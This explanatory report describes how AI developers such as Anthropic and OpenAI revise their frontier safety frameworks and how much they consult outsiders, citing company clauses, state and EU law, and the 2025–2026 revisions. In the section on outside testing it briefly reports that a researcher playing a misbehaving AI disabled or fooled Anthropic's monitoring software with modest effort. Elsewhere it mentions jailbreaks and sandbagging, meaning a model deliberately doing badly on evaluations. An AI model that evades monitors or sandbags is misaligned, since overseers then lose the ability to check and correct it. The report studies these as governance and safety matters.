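# How AI developers consult outside experts and affected people when they change their safety policies

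## What safety frameworks are and what it means to consult on them

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI sets out the severe risks it tests its models for, the safeguards it will apply as the models become more capable, and who in the company decides. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models.

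The companies write these policies themselves and revise them often. But biologists, security researchers and the regulators of other dangerous industries have much of the relevant knowledge, and a bad policy would mostly harm people who have never worked for an AI company. Consultation is one way to involve these people. The deciding body asks outsiders for their views before a decision is final, but still makes the decision itself.

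### What a framework contains

METR compared the twelve policies and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access to a model's dangerous abilities | 12 |
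| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | Testing that avoids underestimating a model | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | When and how often it tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the policy will change over time | 12 |

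The counts show only whether a framework includes an element, and very little is enough to qualify. For example, Naver, a South Korean internet company, counts as having an update policy because it promises to keep its framework current.

Most of the rest of a safety framework depends on its capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), for example, sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to several safeguards for these models. Classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, block dangerous content, though trusted users can get exemptions. Red teams (people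 who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and outsiders working for bounties look for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past the safeguards. Security controls protect the model's weights.

Alongside its own plans, Anthropic recommends a standard for the whole industry. Under this standard, a developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights.

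Every term here depends on a judgement that measurement does not settle. Someone had to decide that the science graduate is the right person to worry about, how much help is "significant", and how strong an argument is strong enough. The original RSP made if-then commitments, under which stricter safeguards followed if a model passed a given level. When it rewrote the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them is only weak evidence that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. In such cases Anthropic has applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

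### Why companies revise their frameworks

Developers make some revisions because their models can do more. In 2023 the models were essentially chat programs; by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. Developers expected to revise their first frameworks. OpenAI (2023) called its own risk levels "speculative" and planned to refine them as research came in.

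Incidents can also lead to changes, at least according to companies' written policies. In a clause that METR collected, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it may conduct a post-mortem after a dangerous event and change its risk management in response. Google DeepMind commits to updating its framework early if it has reason to think that the framework, or its compliance with it, has seriously fallen short.

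Before 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if one careful company paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may be right, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, which is a reason for someone else to examine the argument.

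Laws also lead developers to revise their frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks, and California also requires large developers to review theirs every year. For all these reasons, frameworks change often. Anthropic brought five versions of the RSP into force between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though several of the changes were small.

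The questions for outsiders depend on the cause of the change. A new capability mostly raises questions of fact. When a company cites competition, outsiders have to consider how much risk it may impose on others because its rivals would impose more, and a specialist in pathogens has no special authority on that question.

### Testing, review and input on the text

When a company reports that it worked with outside experts, it may mean any of three activities.

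In outside testing, a tester gets access to a model and finds out what it can do or how its safeguards fail. Examples in OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, issued before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, include a network of outside red-teamers, work with the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and capability tests of o1-preview and o1 by the American and British AI safety institutes. Testers can also probe the systems around a model. METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, though monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

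Outside reviewers judge whether a company's argument supports its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and giving its reasons for going ahead. An external reviewer reads the report, usually along with confidential evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. At the time, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

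Input on the policy text concerns the rules themselves, such as where a threshold lies, which safeguards it calls for, and who decides. There is much less evidence of this kind of input. OpenAI listed "expert feedback" among the things that would shape its 2025 revision, but did not name the experts or say what it had asked them. After Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, readers noticed that a phrase about AI doubling the rate of progress could also mean doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) reworded the phrase in April and credited the readers' observation.

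That phrase belongs to the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic changed the definition again in July so that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The opening chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the changes to the RSP since the previous report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the RSP, any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold must go to an external reviewer. Whoever decides the wording therefore also decides when outside review becomes compulsory, and testing a model or reviewing a report does not give an outsider a say in that wording.

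Proposals for reform leave the same gap. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation based on five principles, which Mathur set out in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, but they do not include outside comment on a company's own framework.

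### The steps of a consultation

Any consultation, however informal, follows the same steps, and any of them can go wrong. The company chooses a question and whom to ask, shows them a draft and the evidence, collects their views, responds to them, decides, publishes the result, and later checks how the decision has worked.

A company consulting on its safety policy may ask too narrow a question. If it asks virologists only whether its classifiers are strong enough, it will learn something useful, but not whether it should go ahead when its rivals have weaker ones. It may also choose people who are unlikely to challenge it. Anthropic bars organisations with a financial stake in the company, and teams whose success depends entirely on its continued goodwill, from reviewing its Risk Reports. The same concern about independence applies to anyone it consults about the policy.

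Some of the evidence is secret for good reasons, so the people consulted may see only a summary and be unable to comment on the rest. A full account of how a model could help to make a weapon, for example, would help people who want to make one. Commercial secrecy is more awkward, because the company decides what counts as commercially sensitive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish about METR's 2026 study of the speed of the company's research. He wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

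When the company collects views, well-organised groups may drown out the rest, and people who hope for further contracts may soften their criticism. Replying to contributors is the easiest step to skip. Without a written reply, a contributor cannot tell whether the company rejected a point or never read it, and nobody else can tell whether the consultation changed anything. The people making the decision may have made up their minds before they consulted anyone. They may also avoid responsibility for their choice by presenting it as expert consensus. Finally, the company may publish a new version without recording what changed or why.

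Checking later suffers most from how fast the field moves. By the time the studies of biological risk finished, more powerful models were already available. A company that takes three months to consult on a threshold may have the same problem.

### Whom to ask, and why

People usually give three reasons for consulting, and each points to a different guest list.

If the aim is better information, the company needs experts who know something it does not. For the biological weapons threshold, these are specialists in pathogens and people who are good at breaking classifiers. They don't need to be representative, because one person is enough to spot a flaw.

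Consulting for legitimacy rests on the idea that people should have some say over the risks that others impose on them. It means consulting affected parties, the people who bear the consequences of a policy whether or not they use the product or have any expertise. Here they include everyone who could catch an engineered disease, as well as the biology students and laboratory workers whose honest questions the classifiers block. Ten virologists may give good advice on pathogens, but they cannot represent either group.

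Accountability means the company must explain itself to someone who can impose consequences for a bad answer. This calls for bodies with formal powers, such as boards and regulators. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose its board, can demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI models must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. An independent reviewer with no formal power can still hold a company to account to some degree, provided the reviewer is free to publish.

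Problems arise when a company consults people for one purpose and claims that the consultation served another. For example, a panel of ordinary people might be good at judging how many refused questions from students are acceptable for a given reduction in risk, but it would be a poor judge of whether a classifier resists jailbreaks.

### Arnstein's ladder

The question of how much influence consulted people should have predates AI. The best-known framing is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American urban programmes. It ranks eight forms of participation by how much power they give participants. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials stage participation to win people over or correct them. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, in which people may hear and speak but cannot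 ensure that anyone acts on what they say. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, in which citizens share decisions or take them over.

Arnstein called the middle rungs tokenism. They include consultation alone, because the deciding body can ignore what it hears and still claim to have considered every side.

The main objection is that giving participants more power is not always better. A handful of experts with a veto over a safety framework would be accountable to nobody, and the general public might have less influence than before. People who share in a decision also find it hard to criticise it later, which is a serious drawback if they were useful because they were independent. Many experts want only to point out a mistake and leave the responsibility with the company.

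This objection is strongest when a company consults to gather information, because a good argument can improve a policy even if the person making it has no vote. It is much weaker when the company claims that consultation makes its policy legitimate. People who must live with a risk have reason to want more than a chance to be heard, and a company that tells them this is enough is judging the limits of its own power.

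## Rules for changing a framework in company policy and in law

Most safety frameworks include a rule for changing them. This rule matters to outsiders as much as the thresholds do, because it determines how long they can rely on a threshold and whether they will hear of a change in time to object.

None of the seven large developers compared below gives people outside its own governance a right to comment before a change takes effect. California and New York require developers to publish changes afterwards, and the European Union's code of practice requires them to send the regulator a copy promptly. A voluntary pledge that the companies made in Seoul in 2024 comes closest to requiring advance consultation, but it has no deadlines and nobody enforces it.

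### What the companies' clauses contain

| Company and text | Who proposes | Who approves | Must it ask outsiders? | When it publishes text and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Text and a record of differences by the effective date |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Safety Advisory Group, five named officers or executive leadership | Not stated; two board-level bodies oversee material updates | No | Changes and reasons within 30 days of a material update |
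| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No | No deadline |
| Meta, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No | No deadline |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Not stated | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews updates before adoption | No | On adoption, "where appropriate" |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No | No deadline |
| xAI, 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | No | Intends to publish updates; no deadline |

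The last five rows describe the update clauses in the companies' 2025 texts, and later versions may contain more. Where the entry is "Not stated", someone in the company presumably approves changes, but the clause does not identify them, so an outsider does not know whom to persuade or hold responsible.

Microsoft has the fullest of the five clauses and promises to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. Amazon promises to revisit its framework at least once a year and after significant technological developments. Google DeepMind also promises to update its framework yearly, drawing on its record of compliance, published research, test results and information from industry forums. Those forums provide outside knowledge, but mostly from other developers. Meta expects to add, remove or revise the catastrophes it plans for as understanding improves, but doesn't commit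 to a timetable.

### Anthropic's clause

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to the RSP. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, and record in a changelog how it differs from the old one.

This wording implies that the trustees give their views before the board votes, but it sets no minimum time for them to study a draft. The board does not have to follow their advice or reply to it, and Anthropic does not have to publish it. The public might therefore never learn that the board had approved a change that every trustee opposed.

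The publication rule is stricter than those of the other companies, but it gives outsiders no time to comment because Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect. The rule requires Anthropic to publish what changed but not why, though Anthropic usually gives reasons anyway. It published an explanation of version 3.0, a complete rewrite, on 24 February 2026, the day that version took effect. The changelog entry for version 3.0 has only two sentences, one of which refers readers to the explanation. Anthropic offers marked-up comparisons with the previous text for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but lists none for version 3.0, which changed the most. A table matching old commitments to new ones would have helped, since a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read.

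Outsiders have a larger role in other parts of the RSP. Anthropic "usually" seeks feedback from trusted external parties when it drafts a Risk Report. About once a year, it also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could find that the board had failed to consult the Trust about a change, but would not be asked whether the change was a good one. Anthropic goes much further in its recommendations for the industry, where it says third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, though for now it keeps control of the text of its own policy.

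In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the policy rests on trust because the company can change it at any time. This slightly understates the procedure, since the board must vote and the new text must be public. But outsiders cannot stop or delay a change, so the description is fair for most readers.

Anthropic may soon replace version 3.4, the July text. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, Anthropic stated in an amended share-offering document that it was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. The same report describes the company as possibly close to its threshold for automated AI research, whereas Zinner read the November filing as saying that the company had already met it.

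### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is the only body outside management and the board that Anthropic must consult about a change. Anthropic set it up in 2023 with five trustees, whose backgrounds included global health, security policy and AI safety research. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets the Trust elect some of Anthropic's directors, and under the original design that number would grow to a majority of the board.

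The Trust's powers under the RSP vary a good deal from one matter to another.

| Matter | What the Trust can do |
|---|---|
| A change to the RSP | Give its views to the board |
| An ordinary Risk Report | Read it after the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it |
| A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Approve it or block it |
| Redactions in a Risk Report | Declare that the public version omits too much for readers to judge it |
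| External review of a Risk Report | Demand one, and approve or reject the reviewer |

If the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must approve the report, so either can block it.

The Trust can therefore veto some decisions made under the RSP, but not changes to the RSP itself. In principle, the board could hear the trustees' objections and then amend the policy to remove their veto. Anthropic added the trustees' powers over external review by amendment in April 2026 and could remove those powers the same way.

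The Trust has more influence in practice than this suggests, because it chooses many of the board's members. But replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to settle a disagreement about a threshold. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent.

How far the trustees count as outsiders depends on why they are consulted. They are useful for accountability because they do not profit from Anthropic's growth, so they are better placed than its executives to ask whether commercial pressure lies behind a change. In other ways they resemble a second board, since they receive confidential briefings and the RSP does not require anyone to publish their advice. They also have no mandate from affected parties, because neither the public nor the biology students whose questions the classifiers block can choose or remove a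 trustee.

### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI last revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. A separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets the legal requirements of California and the European Union. When it published the separate document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

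Of the two companies' current texts, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the more detailed amendment clause. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, can propose an update, as can the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief officers for information security and compliance, the general counsel, and executive leadership. OpenAI's lawyers run the process and decide which updates are necessary. The company presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". The clause is titled "Update and approval process", but it does not specify who approves updates.

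Under a separate section, OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts and "other stakeholders" to help assess risks or decide whether safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't have to consult anyone. The examples are mostly of outside testing and review: independent evaluations, stress tests of safeguards, and expert opinions on whether a proposed release is safe. None involves commenting on a draft of the framework.

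In its passage on identifying risks, OpenAI says it uses feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and government agencies, "where appropriate", to decide which dangers count as severe. Experts could therefore influence the framework itself by persuading the company to add a category of risk. But the update process does not include this consultation as a step, and OpenAI does not promise to record whom it asked or what they said.

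OpenAI also assesses the framework at least every 12 months. The factors it lists include changes in the law, new model capabilities, better safeguards, incidents elsewhere in the industry, and new standards, but not comments from outsiders.

OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it engages with experts inside and outside the company to inform its work and to build confidence that it is meeting its commitments. These aims can conflict, since the expert who improves a policy the most may be the least reassured. The arrangement may soon change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

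### Changes that need no amendment

An amendment clause applies only when a company changes the framework's text, so it doesn't cover a change in how the company interprets that text, or important details that the company puts in another document.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for judgement calls about what the RSP means. For the threshold on automated AI research, for example, someone must decide whether it is plausible that faster progress is "substantially attributable" to automation. A strict reading could keep the company below the threshold without changing the wording. In July 2026 Anthropic resolved a different question about this threshold by amending the text, which made the answer public, whereas an internal ruling might not have been published.

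In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the test tasks its policy specified for measuring a model's autonomy. It believed the new tests were better, but acknowledged that the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. The new version of the policy removed the ambiguity and no longer specified the tests in advance. Anthropic argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This is reasonable, but an easier or harder test can change which models count as dangerous just as much as a new definition can. Anthropic can now switch tests without the board's approval or the views of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

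Other commitments are in separate documents with looser rules. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for improving the company's safeguards. Anthropic can revise these goals, though it will "strive to avoid" lowering them simply because it cannot meet them. It must discuss any changes in its next Risk Report. If it departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it generally discloses this in a later one, so the public may not learn of it for months.

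The same happened with the policy on how staff report violations of the RSP. Anthropic released a revised version internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March.

### What the law requires

SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

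Developers do not have to show anyone a draft. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, which means outside testing and review. It must also describe how the company revisits and updates the framework, but that process does not have to include outsiders. A company can therefore redefine what counts as a dangerous model without consulting any. By contrast, California's Department of Technology must take into account input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies when it recommends changes to the law's definitions.

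The law does not define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether a change is material. Raising a threshold for biological weapons plainly is, but clarifications are harder to classify. In April 2026, Anthropic described its rewording of the automated-research threshold as mostly a clarification, while acknowledging "some substantive changes".

It may also be unclear which document the law covers. Anthropic meets its duties under SB 53 through separate compliance frameworks, while the RSP remains a voluntary policy. The 30-day rule applies most clearly to the compliance document, so a change to the RSP alone might not trigger it. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its RSP and contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right,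 the law's disclosure rule covers the weaker document. OpenAI's use of two documents raises the same problem.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its rules for changing a framework closely follow California's. Developers must review their framework every year, and they have 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it.

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice accept more detailed duties. They must assess their framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework or their compliance with it has become seriously inadequate. A serious incident could be such a reason. The assessment covers whether the framework still suits the risks and whether the company has followed it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text has changed.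 The company must give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.

This is the fastest legal route for anyone outside the company to learn of a change, and the AI Office can demand information and corrective measures. But the office does not approve updates in advance, and the company need not consult anyone else. The code also calls on signatories to describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model, though a company may answer that they do not.

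The public may also see less of a framework than the regulator does, because the code requires companies to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as this public summary. If a company changed a detail that appears only in the full document, the AI Office would see the change but the public would not.

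Illinois SB 315 is different because it relies on audits. If an auditor checks only whether a company has followed its framework, loosening a threshold makes the audit easier to pass. An auditor who could also question whether the framework was adequate would be a stronger check, but the audit would still come after the change.

The laws leave so much to the companies partly because they build on a practice that the companies invented. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislators made parts of the practice compulsory, mainly publishing a framework and keeping to it, but the developers still write the contents.

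Even these duties may not last in the United States. A draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in 2026, would have overridden much state AI law. thezvi judged the bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have displaced so much state law.

### The Seoul commitments

All seven companies signed the Seoul pledge, formally called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Two of the commitments concern outsiders.

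The better-known promise is about transparency. Companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety framework and their compliance with it. This wording usefully separates assessing the framework from testing the models, so a company that lists its red-teamers has explained only part of what it promised to. But the words "if at all" mean that a company can keep the promise by saying that nobody outside was involved.

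The other appears in the commitment on thresholds. Companies agreed that they should define the thresholds at which risks become intolerable "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They also agreed to explain how they had decided on them. This input has to come before a threshold is final, so this is the only one of these rules that calls for consultation in advance.

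The requirement is still weak. The company decides whom to trust, and one private conversation with a friendly expert could satisfy it. The Seoul text does not make clear whether the promise applies each time a company revises a threshold, though it would mean little if it applied only to the first version. There is also no penalty for breaking the promise. At most, critics can cite the text after any revision and fairly ask which trusted actors the company consulted about the threshold and what they said.

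### A threshold loosened on 1 March

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can significantly help a science graduate make a known biological weapon. From 1 March 2027, the framework will require them only if the model can guide the graduate through the whole process. A model that helps with several of the hardest steps, but not all of them, will no longer need the stronger safeguards.

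The developer is large enough for the California and New York laws to apply, and it has signed the EU code. It confirms the change on the day the change takes effect, and the threshold appears in every relevant document.

| Rule | Who outside management and the board must hear, and what | By when |
|---|---|---|
| A clause like Anthropic's | The Trust, which gives its views | Before the board approves the change |
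| A clause like Anthropic's | The public, which gets the text and a record of differences | 1 March |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office, which gets the unredacted text and changelog | 8 March |
| A clause like OpenAI's | The public, which gets the changes and reasons | 31 March |
| California's SB 53 | The public, which gets the text and a justification | 31 March |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public, which gets the text and a justification | 31 March |
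| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor | The next audit |
| Seoul commitments | "Trusted actors", who give input on the threshold | While the company is defining it; no date |

A developer with a clause like Anthropic's would have to consult the trustees before the change. Under the Seoul pledge, any developer should also have spoken to some trusted actors, but nobody could check this unless the developer chose to name them. No rule in the table gives independent biologists, public health agencies or members of the public a chance to comment while the developer can still easily change its mind.

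Because the developer has 30 days to explain the change, it could release a model on 2 March under the looser threshold, and people could use it for four weeks before the explanation was due. California also requires developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, so a careful reader might notice the new threshold there before the developer explains it. But by then the model would be out, and customers would have begun to rely on it.

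If the developer loosened the threshold in its voluntary policy but not in its compliance document, it could argue that the state deadlines did not apply. The public would then depend on the company's own amendment clause. Under a clause like Anthropic's, readers would still see the new text on 1 March, but most of the 2025 clauses in the first table set no deadline.

There are good reasons not to require consultation before every change. A company that finds a new way around its safeguards should be able to tighten its policy the same day, and publishing a draft might reveal the weakness to people who would exploit it. Having to publish reasons afterwards may also lead executives to drop a change that they know they could not defend in public.

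But these reasons apply mostly to changes that tighten a framework. A company that wants to loosen a threshold is rarely responding to an emergency. Usually it wants to release a model, and the cost of waiting is commercial. A rule could let companies tighten their frameworks at once but require them to publish any loosening, with reasons, 30 days before it takes effect. Under that rule, the developer in the example would have had to publish its new biological weapons threshold by 30 January.

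## How Anthropic and OpenAI revised their frameworks in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework again. Neither company seems to have published a draft for comment. They have disclosed a good deal about their changes but very little about whom they consulted.

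| Revision | Outsiders who saw a draft | What they said | What changed in response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI thanked outside researchers and industry peers but named none | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| RSP 3.0, February 2026 | METR's policy director, according to TIME | He told TIME about his concerns | Not disclosed |
| RSP 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | None named | Readers of version 3.0 found two passages unclear | Anthropic reworded both in version 3.1 |
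| Preparedness Framework rewrite, announced August 2026 | None named | Not disclosed | No new text had appeared by mid-November |

Where the table has gaps, the companies may still have consulted people in private. Both have close contacts among safety researchers, who may have given detailed comments. But outsiders cannot check whether any such comments were good or whether the company acted on them.

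### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI released its first framework as a "beta" and invited feedback on it. Sixteen months later, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five tests for deciding which risks to plan for. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new". It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning the harm would come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo.

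Three areas passed these tests: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Several others did not yet pass, so OpenAI put them on a research list. These include nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation.

OpenAI also reduced its capability levels to two. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

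Two of the changes drew particular criticism. The first was the removal of persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that some of this work belonged elsewhere, but objected that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. The only reason he could find for leaving persuasion out was the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, which a gradual shift in public opinion could fail despite doing enormous damage.

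OpenAI's choice has some merit. Fortune (2025) cited research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, so a persuasive model isn't necessarily dangerous. The EU was also considering a similar choice. According to Fortune, some Members of the European Parliament were complaining at the time that a draft of the EU's code of practice had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

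The other disputed change lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them, and outsiders can easily check only the public acknowledgement.

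A third criticism, from a reader's critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, was that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without specifying them. This criticism became more important in September 2026, when OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time.

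OpenAI thanked "external researchers and industry peers" for contributing to the revision, but did not say whether they had read a draft or only offered general advice. They may have raised all of these objections, which OpenAI then considered and rejected, or they may have raised none because OpenAI asked the wrong people or asked too little. The April 2025 text is still the latest version, so the public objections have not yet led to an amendment.

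### What Anthropic changed in RSP 3.0

In a more far-reaching rewrite on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following on its own. The rewrite introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments.

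Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. Anthropic describes two situations in which it would hold back a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
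- **Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures.** Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can.

If a rival adopts one much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. Neither commitment to delay applies when the race is close and even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it would use its own judgement at the time.

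In its announcement, Anthropic explained the rewrite by reviewing what it had hoped the RSP would achieve. It said the policy had led it to build better safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act, but this mostly failed because the evidence was ambiguous and the American government had shifted its focus to competitiveness.

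Anthropic also doubted that it could on its own meet the requirements for more capable models. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that defining its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them would have betrayed the purpose of the policy, and that it was more honest to change the structure before its models reached those levels.

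Anthropic's announcement does not mention any outside review of a draft, but TIME reported that Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early one with Anthropic's permission. He liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually with no single moment to set off an alarm. The announcement does not address this concern, so it is unclear whether his review changed anything. One early reader from an organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models is narrow consultation for a change of this size.

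### The dispute over the dropped commitments

Critics of version 3.0 made two main complaints. One was that people had relied on the commitments Anthropic dropped. For example, an engineer might have joined the company because of them, or a legislator might have accepted a weaker law because the leading developers had already promised to stop if their safeguards fell short. Anthropic had given people some reason to rely on its central promise, which was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. When it loosened other parts of the policy in October 2024, it said in the changelog that it was "maintaining" this commitment, but it abandoned the unconditional version sixteen months later.

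The other complaint was that a promise cannot bind a company that can revise it at will. A promise made in advance is meant to restrain the company later, when it has strong reasons to go ahead. If the company can rewrite the promise at that point, the promise restrains it only when it would have stopped anyway.

Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, an employee who publicly defended the rewrite, replied that unilateral commitments no longer served safety. They argued that a careful developer that stops while others continue loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic had also always described the RSP as a living document, so it had not promised anyone that the policy would stay the same.

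That last point is weaker than it looks, because people who read "living document" could reasonably expect better tests and clearer thresholds, but not necessarily expect the central promise to be dropped. And if the phrase covers any change at all, the critics' second complaint is correct.

A company that wants to revise its promise has to win a board vote and defend the new text to hostile readers. These requirements probably prevent some changes, though they did not prevent this one, so the critics also overstate their case if they mean that a revisable promise is worthless.

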